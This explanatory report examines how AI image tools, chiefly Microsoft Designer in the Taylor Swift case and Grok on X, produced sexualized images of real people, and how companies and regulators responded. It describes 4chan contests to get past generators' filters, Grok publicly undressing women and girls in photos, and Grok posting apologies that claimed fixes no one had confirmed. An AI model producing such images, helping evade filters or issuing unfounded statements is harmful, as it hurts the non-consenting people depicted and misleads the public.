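# Sexualized images of real people from mainstream AI image tools, and how companies and regulators responded

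## How general-purpose image tools produce sexualized pictures of real people, and who bears the harm

AI image tools are programs that produce or alter pictures on a written instruction. Since 2024 people have used several of the most popular ones to make sexualized images of real people who never agreed to it, meaning images that show a person nude, in revealing clothing or in a sexual pose. In January 2024 explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X, and Microsoft afterwards changed its image tool Designer. The largest episode came at the turn of 2025 to 2026, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered users on X by publicly posting altered photographs of women and girls by the thousand. Authorities in Asia, Europe and North America responded with blocks, investigations, lawsuits and new laws. (The company's official name has been SpaceXAI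 since 2 February 2026, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company* (2026), though much of the press still writes xAI.)

The real person shown in such an image, the depicted person, is often not a customer of the company whose tool made it. She may never have used the tool or heard of it. This affects how companies behave, because someone who was never a customer lacks most of the ways customers can put pressure on a company.

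### Generating a picture and editing a photograph

Many image generators learn from very large collections of captioned pictures. The developer adds random noise to the pictures and adjusts the model until it can remove the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the user's text, until an image that fits the text remains. In this process, called text-to-image generation, the user supplies only text, so the model can draw a recognisable face only if the training collection held many labelled pictures of that person. In practice, this limits it to celebrities and politicians.

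In image editing, the user supplies a photograph along with the instruction. The model keeps the face, hair and room, and redraws the parts the user wants changed. Because the likeness comes from the photograph, the person need not appear in the model's training data. Where the model removes clothes, it invents a body based on other bodies in that data, but the face is real, and people who know the person will recognise it.

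Editing also removed the need for skill. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) dates the first wave of such fakes to December 2017 on Reddit. Users then pasted celebrities' faces into pornography with software that took expertise to run and often gave poor results. Now a yearbook photograph or a social media post is enough, and the work takes minutes. Where a chatbot answers publicly inside a social network, the user does not have to save the photograph first.

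Targets now seem less likely to be celebrities. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 explicit AI fakes of real people from the message board 4chan and found that 55.8 per cent of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier studies. Some of that gap may come from where the researchers looked, since the earlier studies examined dedicated websites and model collections. But one would expect a shift away from celebrities when making a fake requires only a single photo of the person.

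In 2023, school pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, fed ordinary clothed photographs of female classmates into a commercial app and shared the resulting nudes in group chats. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the case as an example in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for which they coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They point out that the girls had never used the app, so no control aimed at its users, such as an age check or a parental setting on the girls' own phones, could have protected them.

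### Specialist apps and mainstream tools

The Almendralejo app was one of many built for nudification, which means using AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed or nearly so. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) identified nearly 200 programs that let people without technical knowledge do this. Some run on websites or through the messaging service Telegram, and others were available in ordinary app stores. In a 2026 count cited by Ding and colleagues, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps with this ability in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Together the apps had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, though some of that revenue may have come from their other uses. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

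Removed tools tend to reappear. When Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people's likenesses in April 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. Small operators can also reopen under a new name. A nudification app's only product is the harmful image, so its owner has no reason to stop offering it unless the app closes.

Mainstream tools can produce similar pictures. WIRED found that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put photographed women into bikinis, and Grok did so in public. Because these products have large audiences, one lax setting can do more damage than an obscure website could easily do. They also have known owners with shareholders, business partners and a reputation, and for most of these products, sexualized images are a small part of what users make. The owner can change the setting for everyone at once,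 and whether it does depends much more on its reasons for acting than on whether anyone can find it.

### Nude, nearly nude and the legal terms

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) covers intimate or sexual images, real or generated, that someone makes or shares without the depicted person's consent. Researchers define its scope differently. Ding and colleagues include threats to make or share such images. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the forums where people exchange nudification tools, limits synthetic NCII to computer-generated images of real people, excluding fictional characters.

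Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors as defined by law, and in many countries it includes generated images. Consent is irrelevant because a child cannot give it. The legal definition is narrower than everyday usage, so an edited picture of a minor in revealing clothing may be plainly sexualized without meeting a given country's definition. A researcher's count of "sexualized images of minors" is therefore not a count of CSAM.

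For images of adults, the dispute is over whether to treat nearly nude pictures like nude ones. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or see-through clothing. If a law covers only nudity, a company can permit such pictures, and a regulator who objects has little to enforce.

A broad Minnesota law, in force since August 2026, forbids services that let users alter or generate a realistic image to show an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original did not show. Its list of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast, so a bikini picture can easily be covered. xAI has sued to overturn the law. In *Minnesota's Nudification Ban Could Punish People Over Parodies and Stripped-Down Selfies*, Brown (2026) sides with the company and argues that the law also covers satire, pictures of a shirtless man, and a user's request for a picture of herself in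 swimwear.

Her objection is strongest where the depicted person agreed, or where the picture is political parody. It is a much weaker argument for drawing the line at nudity. A woman whose colleagues share a fake picture of her in underwear has lost control of her image in much the same way as if the picture showed her naked. A legislature can meet part of the objection by making consent the test, however much skin the picture shows. The European Union did so in its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that produce realistic images of a person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Whether the ban covers the bikini picture will depend on how "intimate parts" is interpreted. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January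 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The researcher Silvia Semenzin pointed out in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) that ideas of what is intimate also differ between cultures. She would make whoever creates or shares the image prove consent.

### Where a company can put a safeguard

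A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so courts are better placed than computers to apply a consent test. This limits every technical safeguard, meaning any measure that stops a tool from producing or showing a forbidden image. In *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss advises makers of image models to filter training data, run automatic classifiers on inputs and outputs, and moderate content. Those measures, plus a check for real people in uploaded photographs, cover the main points at which a company can intervene.

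Developers can first limit what a model produces by filtering its training data. A model trained without nudity will draw it badly. An extreme example is DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app that could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on women. Filtering a collection of billions of pictures is hard. Researchers found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known CSAM in several widely used datasets, including LAION-5B, and Ding and colleagues note that models can produce CSAM even after developers have filtered the training data. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from producing pictures of people in swimwear, since no developer of a general-purpose tool would remove every beach photograph.

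The next safeguard screens the user's request, using either a list of forbidden words or a second model that reads the instruction. This catches bluntly worded requests with little computation and before any image exists. But people can ask for the same thing in countless ways and in any language, and the wording alone does not show whether the photograph is of the user, a consenting model, a stranger or a cartoon.

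Checking the uploaded photograph closes part of that gap. Software can detect a real face, estimate (with errors) whether the person is a minor, and compare the face with a list of public figures. The list protects famous people, but the targets are increasingly people who are not on any list. Jiao and colleagues recommend that companies verify the depicted person's consent before the tool generates the image. That would cover the Almendralejo case, but people outside the service would need a way to give or refuse consent, and the check would slow down every harmless edit of a group photograph. A blunter rule is to refuse all edits that undress a photographed person. This requires no information about consent, but it also turns away a user who wants a beach picture of himself.

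An output filter examines the finished image before anyone sees it, so it can catch content that the wording of the request concealed. The filter's policy determines which images it blocks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, contains a sample social media policy that blocks exposed genitals, female nipples, sexually suggestive poses and any sexualization of minors, but allows bikinis and swimwear. This policy is sensible for holiday photographs, but a filter that applied it correctly to edited photographs of strangers would still pass many of the images that caused the outcry over Grok.

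The last point at which a company can intervene is publication. A company that also runs the social network can keep results private to the user, stop the chatbot from posting them under the depicted person's post, act on reports and remove copies. These steps can greatly limit humiliation, but they come after the image exists and cannot recall a copy that someone has saved or sent elsewhere.

### Who gains and who pays

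When a tool produces a sexualized image of a stranger, the user gets the image he wanted and the company gets usage and perhaps a subscription, but the person depicted is harmed. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. A textbook example is a factory whose waste pollutes a river used by people who buy nothing from it. Neither the user nor the company has a financial reason to consider the harm unless someone makes them.

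The harm is well documented. Ding and colleagues cite research on psychological, physical, financial and reputational damage, and on women who withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. Schools in Australia and South Korea have let students remove their photographs from the yearbook. Euronews (2026) reported on a study that links threats to publish such material with higher odds of self-harm and suicide attempts. Euronews also reported that women and girls make up 99 per cent of deepfake victims, a figure best treated as rough.

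A dissatisfied customer can cancel, but the person depicted has no such option. Even if she closes her social media account, anyone who kept a photograph can still upload it. She also can't bargain with the company, since she often does not know that the image exists. If the company owns the social network as well as the image tool, it loses some usage when women leave the network, and so bears a little of the harm itself. A company that runs only a separate image app does not have that loss.

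The same imbalance affects how strictly a company sets its filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make a million photo edits a day and 1 per cent of them sexualize someone without consent. A filter that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the rest will let 500 bad images through and block 19,800 harmless edits. The company hears from the users it blocked, so if it goes by customer complaints it will loosen the filter, and the extra images will harm people who do not appear in its figures. Jiao and colleagues argue more generally that rules built around the end user can "underincentivize upstream controls".

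The law often leaves the imbalance in place by pursuing the person who typed the request. Ding and colleagues read 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies or their products. Pursuing the user is defensible when the user acted with malice, but it gives the toolmaker little reason to change.

Pressure on the company can still come from elsewhere. Bad publicity can embarrass it and alarm its staff. Apple and Google can threaten to remove its app from their stores, advertisers can leave, and investors can worry about liability. Regulators can investigate and fine it, courts can award damages or order changes, and a government can block the service in its territory. In nearly all of these cases, someone else acts on the depicted person's behalf. The main exception is a lawsuit, which requires her to discover the image, pay a lawyer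 and relive the matter in public. Publicity is most useful to famous people, but the targets are increasingly private people.

Whether any of this works is an empirical matter, and the same five questions apply to each case:

1. Who was harmed? Celebrities, private adults and children attract different amounts of attention and different laws.
2. What did the company change? A new line in the terms of use is a smaller thing than a tool that refuses the request.
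3. How long did the change take, counted from the first public reports?
4. What pressure preceded it? Order in time does not prove cause, especially when a newspaper, a minister and an app store all complain in the same week.
5. Did the change hold on every route to the tool?

The fifth question arises because a company can offer one model through several products. Grok replies publicly through its account on X and is also available as a separate app and website (standalone Grok) with an image and video generator called Grok Imagine. On 9 January 2026, X began letting only paying subscribers request images from the public account, but journalists found that non-paying users could still make sexualized pictures of real people through the website and the app.

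## Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images, January 2024

On 24 January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Within a week, Microsoft had tightened the filters of its image tool Designer, the White House had commented, and four US senators had introduced a bill. The images drew unusual publicity because of Swift's fame, and Microsoft was unusually sensitive to that publicity because it sells mainly to businesses.

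Designer was free at the time and still labeled a "preview". It generated pictures from text using DALL-E 3, a model made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

### How the images reached X

The Swift images came from a game on the message board 4chan, according to the network analysis company Graphika, whose findings appear in BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. Graphika found that users had held daily contests for weeks to get past the filters of commercial image generators and make sexual pictures of well-known women. It traced the Swift images to the board in early January, then to Telegram, then to X. Ben Decker of the threat intelligence firm Memetica said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches* (2024) that one of the viral images was online by 6 January, almost three weeks before the public noticed.

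Reports differ on how many views the images received on X. The New York Times put the most-seen post at 47 million views, according to The Star's *Deepfake porn image of Taylor Swift on X viewed 47 million times* (2024). The Verge counted more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours, while NBC New York reported 27 million views in 19 hours. Since NBC's figure is lower over a longer period, the outlets may have been looking at different posts. These counts may also exceed the number of people who saw the images, because one user can account for several views. "Taylor Swift AI" became a trending topic in some regions, so X's recommendations sent more people to the images.

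### How firm the link to Designer is

The technology news site 404 Media linked the images to Microsoft Designer. Its first report, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, said its journalists had seen the same images in a Telegram group a day before they spread widely on X. The group was dedicated to abusive images of women, and "at least one tool" it used was Microsoft's free generator. This connects Designer to the group but doesn't establish that it made any particular viral image, and the 4chan contests targeted several generators, including OpenAI's own.

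Other evidence doesn't settle whether Designer made the images. NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* reported that the detection company Reality Defender was 90 per cent confident that a diffusion model had made them, but did not try to find out which one. NBC found a watermark from an old website for fake celebrity nudes. Some later accounts, including Platformer's, stated as fact that Designer had created the images, but the AI Incident Database still lists the tool's role as "alleged".

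The best additional evidence is that 404 Media tried the techniques the groups had shared after Microsoft changed the tool and found that they no longer worked. This suggests that they had worked before. Designer could probably produce sexual images of celebrities, and it probably produced at least some of the Swift images, but nobody has shown that it produced those in the post with 47 million views.

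### What Microsoft said and changed

Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story starting to spread, according to Platformer. On Friday 26 January, a spokesperson said that the company was investigating. In the same statement, printed in 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, the spokesperson said that Microsoft's code of conduct already banned adult and non-consensual intimate content and that repeat offenders could lose access.

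The same day, chief executive Satya Nadella recorded an interview with NBC, which broadcast it the following Tuesday. He called the images "alarming and terrible" and said that Microsoft had to "move fast" on safeguards. He spoke of shared norms and of what technology platforms could do together with law enforcement. VentureBeat noted that he stopped short of asking for a new law. By Monday 29 January, Microsoft had said it had strengthened its safety systems, and 404 Media had run its test.

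Microsoft never accepted that its tool had made the images. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, it said that it could not reproduce them, that its explicit-content filters had been running, and that it had "found no evidence that they were bypassed so far". It had strengthened its filtering of text requests anyway, "out of an abundance of caution".

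This is compatible with 404 Media's findings if one reads "bypassed" narrowly. A filter can run normally and still misjudge a request, which an engineer would not call a bypass. The wording let Microsoft fix a weakness without conceding that the weakness had harmed anyone.

The remedy wasn't new either. OpenAI said its own products declined requests naming a public figure, "including Taylor Swift". That rule can't have blocked everything, since the 4chan contests also targeted DALL-E. But it shows that a company could put stricter limits on the same model, and OpenAI had described those limits as a normal part of its service.

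### What X did as the distributor

The images were made elsewhere but spread on X, which eventually suspended the account behind the most-seen post. Early on Friday, X's safety team announced that it was removing all the images it had identified and acting against the accounts that posted them. By then people had reposted the images widely, and copies had reached Facebook and other networks. Swift's fans also reported accounts and flooded the related hashtags with harmless pictures of her.

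Over the weekend X also blocked searches for Swift's name. Joe Benarroch, its head of business operations, called this a temporary step taken out of caution. The block also hid ordinary posts about her, and users could get around it by typing her name slightly differently. Decker said a platform limits searches when it can't be sure it has found every copy of an image. X had cut its moderation teams sharply after Musk bought it in 2022.

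X lifted the block on Monday evening, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), though The Independent found that at least one narrower search term still seemed not to work. X also said it would hire 100 content moderators in Austin, Texas, by the end of the year. Its chief executive was about to testify at a Senate hearing on child sexual exploitation, which would have been reason enough for the announcement, but B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* presents the plan as a response to the images.

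### The warnings from Shane Jones

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had been complaining for almost two months about what he said was a vulnerability in DALL-E 3 that let users get past some of its safeguards. On 1 December 2023 he reported it to his managers and then, on their instructions, to Microsoft's internal security system. He told GeekWire that the security team replied the same day, said the matter did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, suggested that he write to OpenAI, and closed the case. He sent OpenAI the details on 9 December and heard nothing.

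On 14 December, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why. Jones deleted it. On 30 January, six days after the Swift images went viral, he wrote in a letter to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general that he had never received the explanation. He called the images "an example of the type of abuse I was concerned about".

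Microsoft answered that it had investigated and that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image tools. It also said that he should have used internal channels, although he had done so first. According to Microsoft, a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI, which also denied that the technique got past its systems. Without the technical details, an outsider can't tell who was right about the vulnerability.

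It is also unclear whether Jones foresaw this particular abuse. His December letter, reproduced in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), discusses disturbing and violent images and their effect on viewers, but doesn't mention sexual pictures of real people. His account of how Microsoft handled reports is more damaging to the company. According to Jones, the Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five employees, and it didn't assign tracking numbers. A senior leader responsible for Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image tool built on the same model, told him that complaints about the product sent to that office did not reach the product's team.

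The January changes did not satisfy him. In February he wrote an internal post that drew more than 70,000 views, and on 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He said that Copilot Designer sometimes added sexualized women to pictures when the request was innocent. OpenAI had disclosed this tendency in October 2023. He wrote that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool and had then failed to add a warning or raise the age rating of its Android app. The women were invented, so the complaint was about what users might see, not harm to a person depicted.

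Microsoft thanked him for his testing and again recommended its internal channels, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024). *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that two days after the letters, the company was blocking several of the requests he had complained about. The article's examples concern abortion, cannabis and armed teenagers, not the sexualized women.

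### What followed in law

When the images spread, no federal law prohibited sexual deepfakes, and only ten states had addressed them, by Platformer's count. The White House said Congress should consider legislation. Representative Joe Morelle had introduced a bill in May 2023 that would make sharing such images without consent a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but it had not left committee.

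The main new proposal was the DEFIANCE Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Josh Hawley and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 30 January. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an advocacy group, said it had worked with them on the draft, so preparation may well have begun before the Swift images. The sponsors still used the images as their example. That version of the bill did not become law.

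The *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), as printed in the Congressional Record, would have let people sue over a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of them, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Labelling the image as fake would not have been a defence. Plaintiffs could have claimed either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. They would have had ten years to sue, and the court could have let them use a pseudonym.

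These provisions address some of the difficulties that depicted people face in court, especially the publicity, but they would have put little pressure on a company like Microsoft. The bill covered people who knowingly made, shared or solicited a forgery, or who held one and intended to share it, if they knew or recklessly ignored that the depicted person had not consented. Durbin and Graham's summary, *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, describes the remedy as one against "individuals". A company whose software draws a picture automatically could argue that it knew nothing about that picture. The people who did know were anonymous users of 4chan and Telegram, whom a victim would have to identify first.

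The FTC confirmed receiving Jones's March letter and declined to say more. Press coverage from those months mentions no fine or order against Microsoft over the images, from the FTC or any other regulator. Microsoft therefore changed Designer without a penalty, at a time when no federal law on such images could have been enforced against it.

### Whether Swift's fame explains the speed

Microsoft made its first change within hours of the story spreading. The fix that 404 Media tested was in place about four days after the site's first report and eight weeks after Jones's first internal report, although Jones may have been describing a different weakness.

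Microsoft probably responded because the victim was Taylor Swift. Nieman Lab (2024) quoted two 404 Media reporters who wrote that "nobody seems to care until the Swifties show up". Graphika's research supports them. Swift wasn't the public figure the 4chan users targeted most. They had been making sexual images of other famous women with the same tools for weeks, and there is no report that Microsoft responded to those. The abuse had changed little since early January, but by the end of the month tens of millions of people had seen it.

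In March, Microsoft again acted within days, even though the pictures showed no celebrity or other real person. A whistleblower, a letter to a regulator and national press coverage that named the product were enough to bring about at least a narrow change. Microsoft seems to have reacted to publicity about its product, which Swift's fame had generated especially quickly.

Refusing sexual requests about celebrities also cost Microsoft almost nothing in lost business, since Designer was a free preview. A scandal could have cost more, because the company was selling AI products to businesses and was due to report earnings on 30 January to investors who were watching how those products were doing. No public evidence shows how much these motives mattered compared with Swift's fame.

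Fame may also have influenced what Microsoft fixed. Neil Turkewitz, a former music industry executive, objected that the new restrictions protected celebrities and might still allow deepfakes of less famous people. That gap was fairly small in Designer, which accepted only text prompts, but it is serious in a tool that edits photographs.

404 Media tested the fix only days after the change and used known techniques, so its test is limited evidence of whether the fix held. Requests for Swift deepfakes were still appearing on 4chan on 30 January, and Graphika's analyst said that 4chan users treated each new restriction as an obstacle to defeat. Microsoft could restrict only its own tool. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok Imagine had produced nude images of Swift.

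## Grok on X: how the feature spread and what the company changed, May 2025 to March 2026

People on X had been using Grok to undress women in public for at least three months before Grok Imagine produced its nude pictures of Swift. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported the practice for 404 Media on 6 May 2025, after Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, pointed it out. A user would reply to a photograph that a woman had posted and tell Grok to take her clothes off. Grok then replied in the same thread with an altered picture of her in lingerie or a bikini.

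Newcombe noted in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok refused requests for complete nudity and sometimes linked to a separate chat instead of posting the picture. Dozens of users appeared to be making such requests, a practice that seems to have caught on first in Kenya, where a local news site had already reported on it. The problem was still small, and X could have found it by reading Grok's public replies.

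Soon after 404 Media's article, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. But the refusals didn't last, and in June a post on X about Grok complying with requests to undress women drew more than 27 million views, as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. An unnamed person who worked with Grok's image generator told them that users had often asked for such edits since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time.

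### A public request and a public answer

Grok began making pictures in August 2024, at first only in a private chat inside X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest dated record of later changes, though it relies heavily on what the companies told the regulator. In December 2024, xAI switched to its own image model and added it to standalone Grok. In March 2025, xAI let the Grok account on X make pictures from text, and about a month later it let the account edit photographs. Maiberg's article appeared within weeks of the editing feature's release.

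Someone who uses a nudification app has to save a photograph, upload it, collect the result and then decide whether to share it. On X, a user could generate and publish the image by typing one line under the photograph. The request was public, so anyone reading the thread could copy it. The image appeared under the depicted person's own post, where she and people who knew her were likely to see it. Images made through Grok's other routes were visible to other people only if the user shared them.

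xAI made the tool and also owned the account that published the picture. The Grok account posted any picture from the model that passed the filters, so nobody could look at it first and decide against posting it. xAI told the Canadian regulator that the account was in many ways "like any other user account on X", but the owner of an ordinary account normally sees a picture before posting it.

### From the "spicy" mode to the December wave

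In July 2025, xAI replaced its image model with Grok Imagine on every route: the public account, the private chat inside X and standalone Grok. The new model was better at preserving the face from the original photograph. It also had a "spicy" mode that removed protections against adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. Together, these changes put the people depicted at greater risk. The nude pictures of Swift that August appeared even though the user had not asked for nudity, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*.

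On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit image" button to pictures on its site, including pictures that other people had posted. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) pointed out that X's mobile app had offered the same feature since at least April, in a menu that opened when a user held a finger on a picture. On the website, the button appeared when the mouse passed over an image. People who posted pictures had no setting to refuse such edits and could only ask others, in their profile, not to edit their photographs.

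Complaints followed within days. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* opens with its writer wondering whether the story was old. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they learned of the problem and began investigating on 28 December. The same day, Grok posted a sexualized picture of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16.

*Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (PetaPixel, 2026) reports that the bikini trend began with famous figures, and that Elon Musk asked Grok to put him in a bikini and replied "Perfect" to the result. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared the picture. The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the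 nine days after.

Musk can't have started the abuse, since the companies were already investigating it three days earlier. He probably made it much bigger by showing a very large audience what the account would do. The button's effect is harder to judge, because it sent users to standalone Grok, where results were private, while the Canadian regulator found that most of the abuse came from the public account. The button may have contributed mainly by making people aware that they could now alter anyone's picture. Press coverage in January may have had some of the same effect.

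The people depicted included influencers, musicians and actresses, but Conger and colleagues found that others seemed to be ordinary users of X. Some were children. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out on PBS that the photograph might have been posted by someone other than the person in it.

Any defence based on X's terms of service has a weakness, because the licence comes from whoever posted the photograph, who may not be the person in it. Roboin noted that users grant X a broad licence to modify what they post and to pass that right on to others, which might cover edits made with Grok. But a woman in the background of a stranger's holiday picture has granted no licence for it, and even a woman who posted her own picture is unlikely to have had such edits in mind.

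### What X, xAI and Musk said

For about a week, most of the apparent official responses came from the chatbot. One widely quoted post expressed deep regret for the picture of the two girls and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) explained that Grok had generated the post because a user asked for an apology, and that xAI itself had said nothing for days. Another Grok post, quoted in Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026), said "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". Grok had produced a similar text about a "gap in our safeguards" in May 2025, when the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked it to account for itself.

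Such posts are poor evidence of what the company believed or did, because a language model can produce a convincing apology on request, whether or not anyone has told an engineer to fix the fault. But they read like corporate admissions, and some news reports treated them that way. When journalists wrote to the company, it replied only "legacy media lies", according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS.

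X's safety team made the first official statement on Saturday 3 January, saying that it removed illegal content, including CSAM, and suspended the accounts responsible. Musk wrote the same day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Ars Technica noted that the safety team's statement contained no apology for how Grok worked and announced no change to it.

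On 14 January, Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Siddiqui and colleagues also quote him as saying that Grok would refuse anything illegal because its "operating principle" was to obey the law of each country or state. He added that if "adversarial hacking" of requests produced something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately.

Musk's denial was narrower than the accusation. Most complaints about pictures of minors on X concerned revealing clothing and sexual poses, so he could be right that he knew of no naked images and still not have answered the complaints. The denial was also hard to reconcile with what was already public about standalone Grok. A week earlier, WIRED had reported that material recovered from it included photorealistic depictions of apparently very young people in sexual activity. Whether any of it met a legal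 definition of CSAM was an open question, and Musk had reason to know that.

Under its "operating principle", the company left the bikini pictures to each country's definition of an intimate image. Musk also said that in the United States, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". That rule is defensible because imaginary people cannot be harmed in this way, but it depends on software distinguishing imagined faces from real ones.

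On 10 January, after the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that all options were on the table, including a ban on X, Musk also accused the UK government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". The charge has some force against blocking a whole social network, which would cut off a lot of lawful speech, but much less against demanding that xAI stop its software from undressing people, which would leave users free to post opinions. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, argue that talk of free speech served to obscure the company's ethical responsibility for real harm. On 14 January, X announced much of what the critics had asked for.

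### What the company restricted and what stayed open

| Date | Company step | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2026 | X and Musk warn of penalties for users who request illegal content | Every route |
| 8–9 January | The Grok account on X makes and edits images only for paying subscribers | Editing through X's website and app; standalone Grok, free of charge |
| 14 January | X says the Grok account no longer edits real people into revealing clothing, and that Grok will not generate such images where they are illegal | Standalone Grok, according to press tests |
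| March | Image-making in the Imagine section of standalone Grok becomes a paid feature | Imagine for subscribers; a limited free allowance in the chat section |

The warning of 3 January changed nothing in the product. It also covered only illegal content, which left out many of the bikini pictures.

The subscriber limit became visible on Friday 9 January, although the companies date it to 8 January. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that X had previously offered the image features free, with daily limits, and that the standalone app still did. The Verge found a larger gap, and Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed it. X had stopped people who didn't pay from editing photographs through public replies, but they could still edit the same photographs with the button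 on the website or the menu in the app.

The limit still sharply reduced the number of images the account posted, according to Conger and colleagues, and the remaining free routes kept their results out of the public feed. A user who wanted to humiliate a woman under her own post now had to pay about $8 or save the picture and post it himself. Payment also makes a user easier to identify. But the limit did not restrict what paying users could ask for, and critics said X was now simply charging for the abuse.

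The companies told the Canadian regulator that on 8 January xAI also stopped the Grok account from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. X did not announce such a block until 14 January. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives some independent support for the earlier date. It found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of the account's images around the new year and in fewer than a tenth by 13–14 January. A paywall alone would reduce the number of images, but it would not obviously change their content so much unless paying users wanted very different pictures. A filter was therefore probably working before X announced one.

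*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a newsletter article, describes two restrictions announced late on Wednesday 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, in any country. Requests to generate pictures of real people in such clothing would be refused only for users in places where the law forbade it, a method called geoblocking. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI promised to apply the geoblock to the Grok app as well.

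The first part was a real product change, but the version of the statement read out on PBS tied it to one account, "the Grok account on X globally". Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, presented the announcement as a curb on Grok's "spicy" mode, which makes it sound broader than it was.

Geoblocking is poorly suited to protecting people who are not users, because it normally depends on the user's location and the depicted person may live elsewhere. A country's ban on such images does not protect a woman who lives there if the user who targets her is in a country that permits them. This gap follows from Musk's principle of obeying local law, under which the image is a matter between the company and the user.

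Accounts differ on whether the restrictions reached standalone Grok. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that on 14 January they extended the public account's block to the private chat inside X and to standalone Grok, for all users. Conger and colleagues, writing on 22 January, found that the restrictions did not reach the app or the website. The Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the app after the announcement. The companies' statement and these findings could both be true if xAI installed a filter that worked badly. On the public account, Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

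xAI widened the paywall in March. Press reports from around 19 March said that free users had lost Grok Imagine on both the website and the mobile app. In its reply to the Canadian regulator's preliminary findings, xAI described a slightly narrower change. It said it had ended free image and video generation in standalone Grok's Imagine section and limited it in the chat section. It also said it had improved detection of requests to remove or alter clothing. This paywall has the same limitation as the January one.

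### The case for holding users responsible

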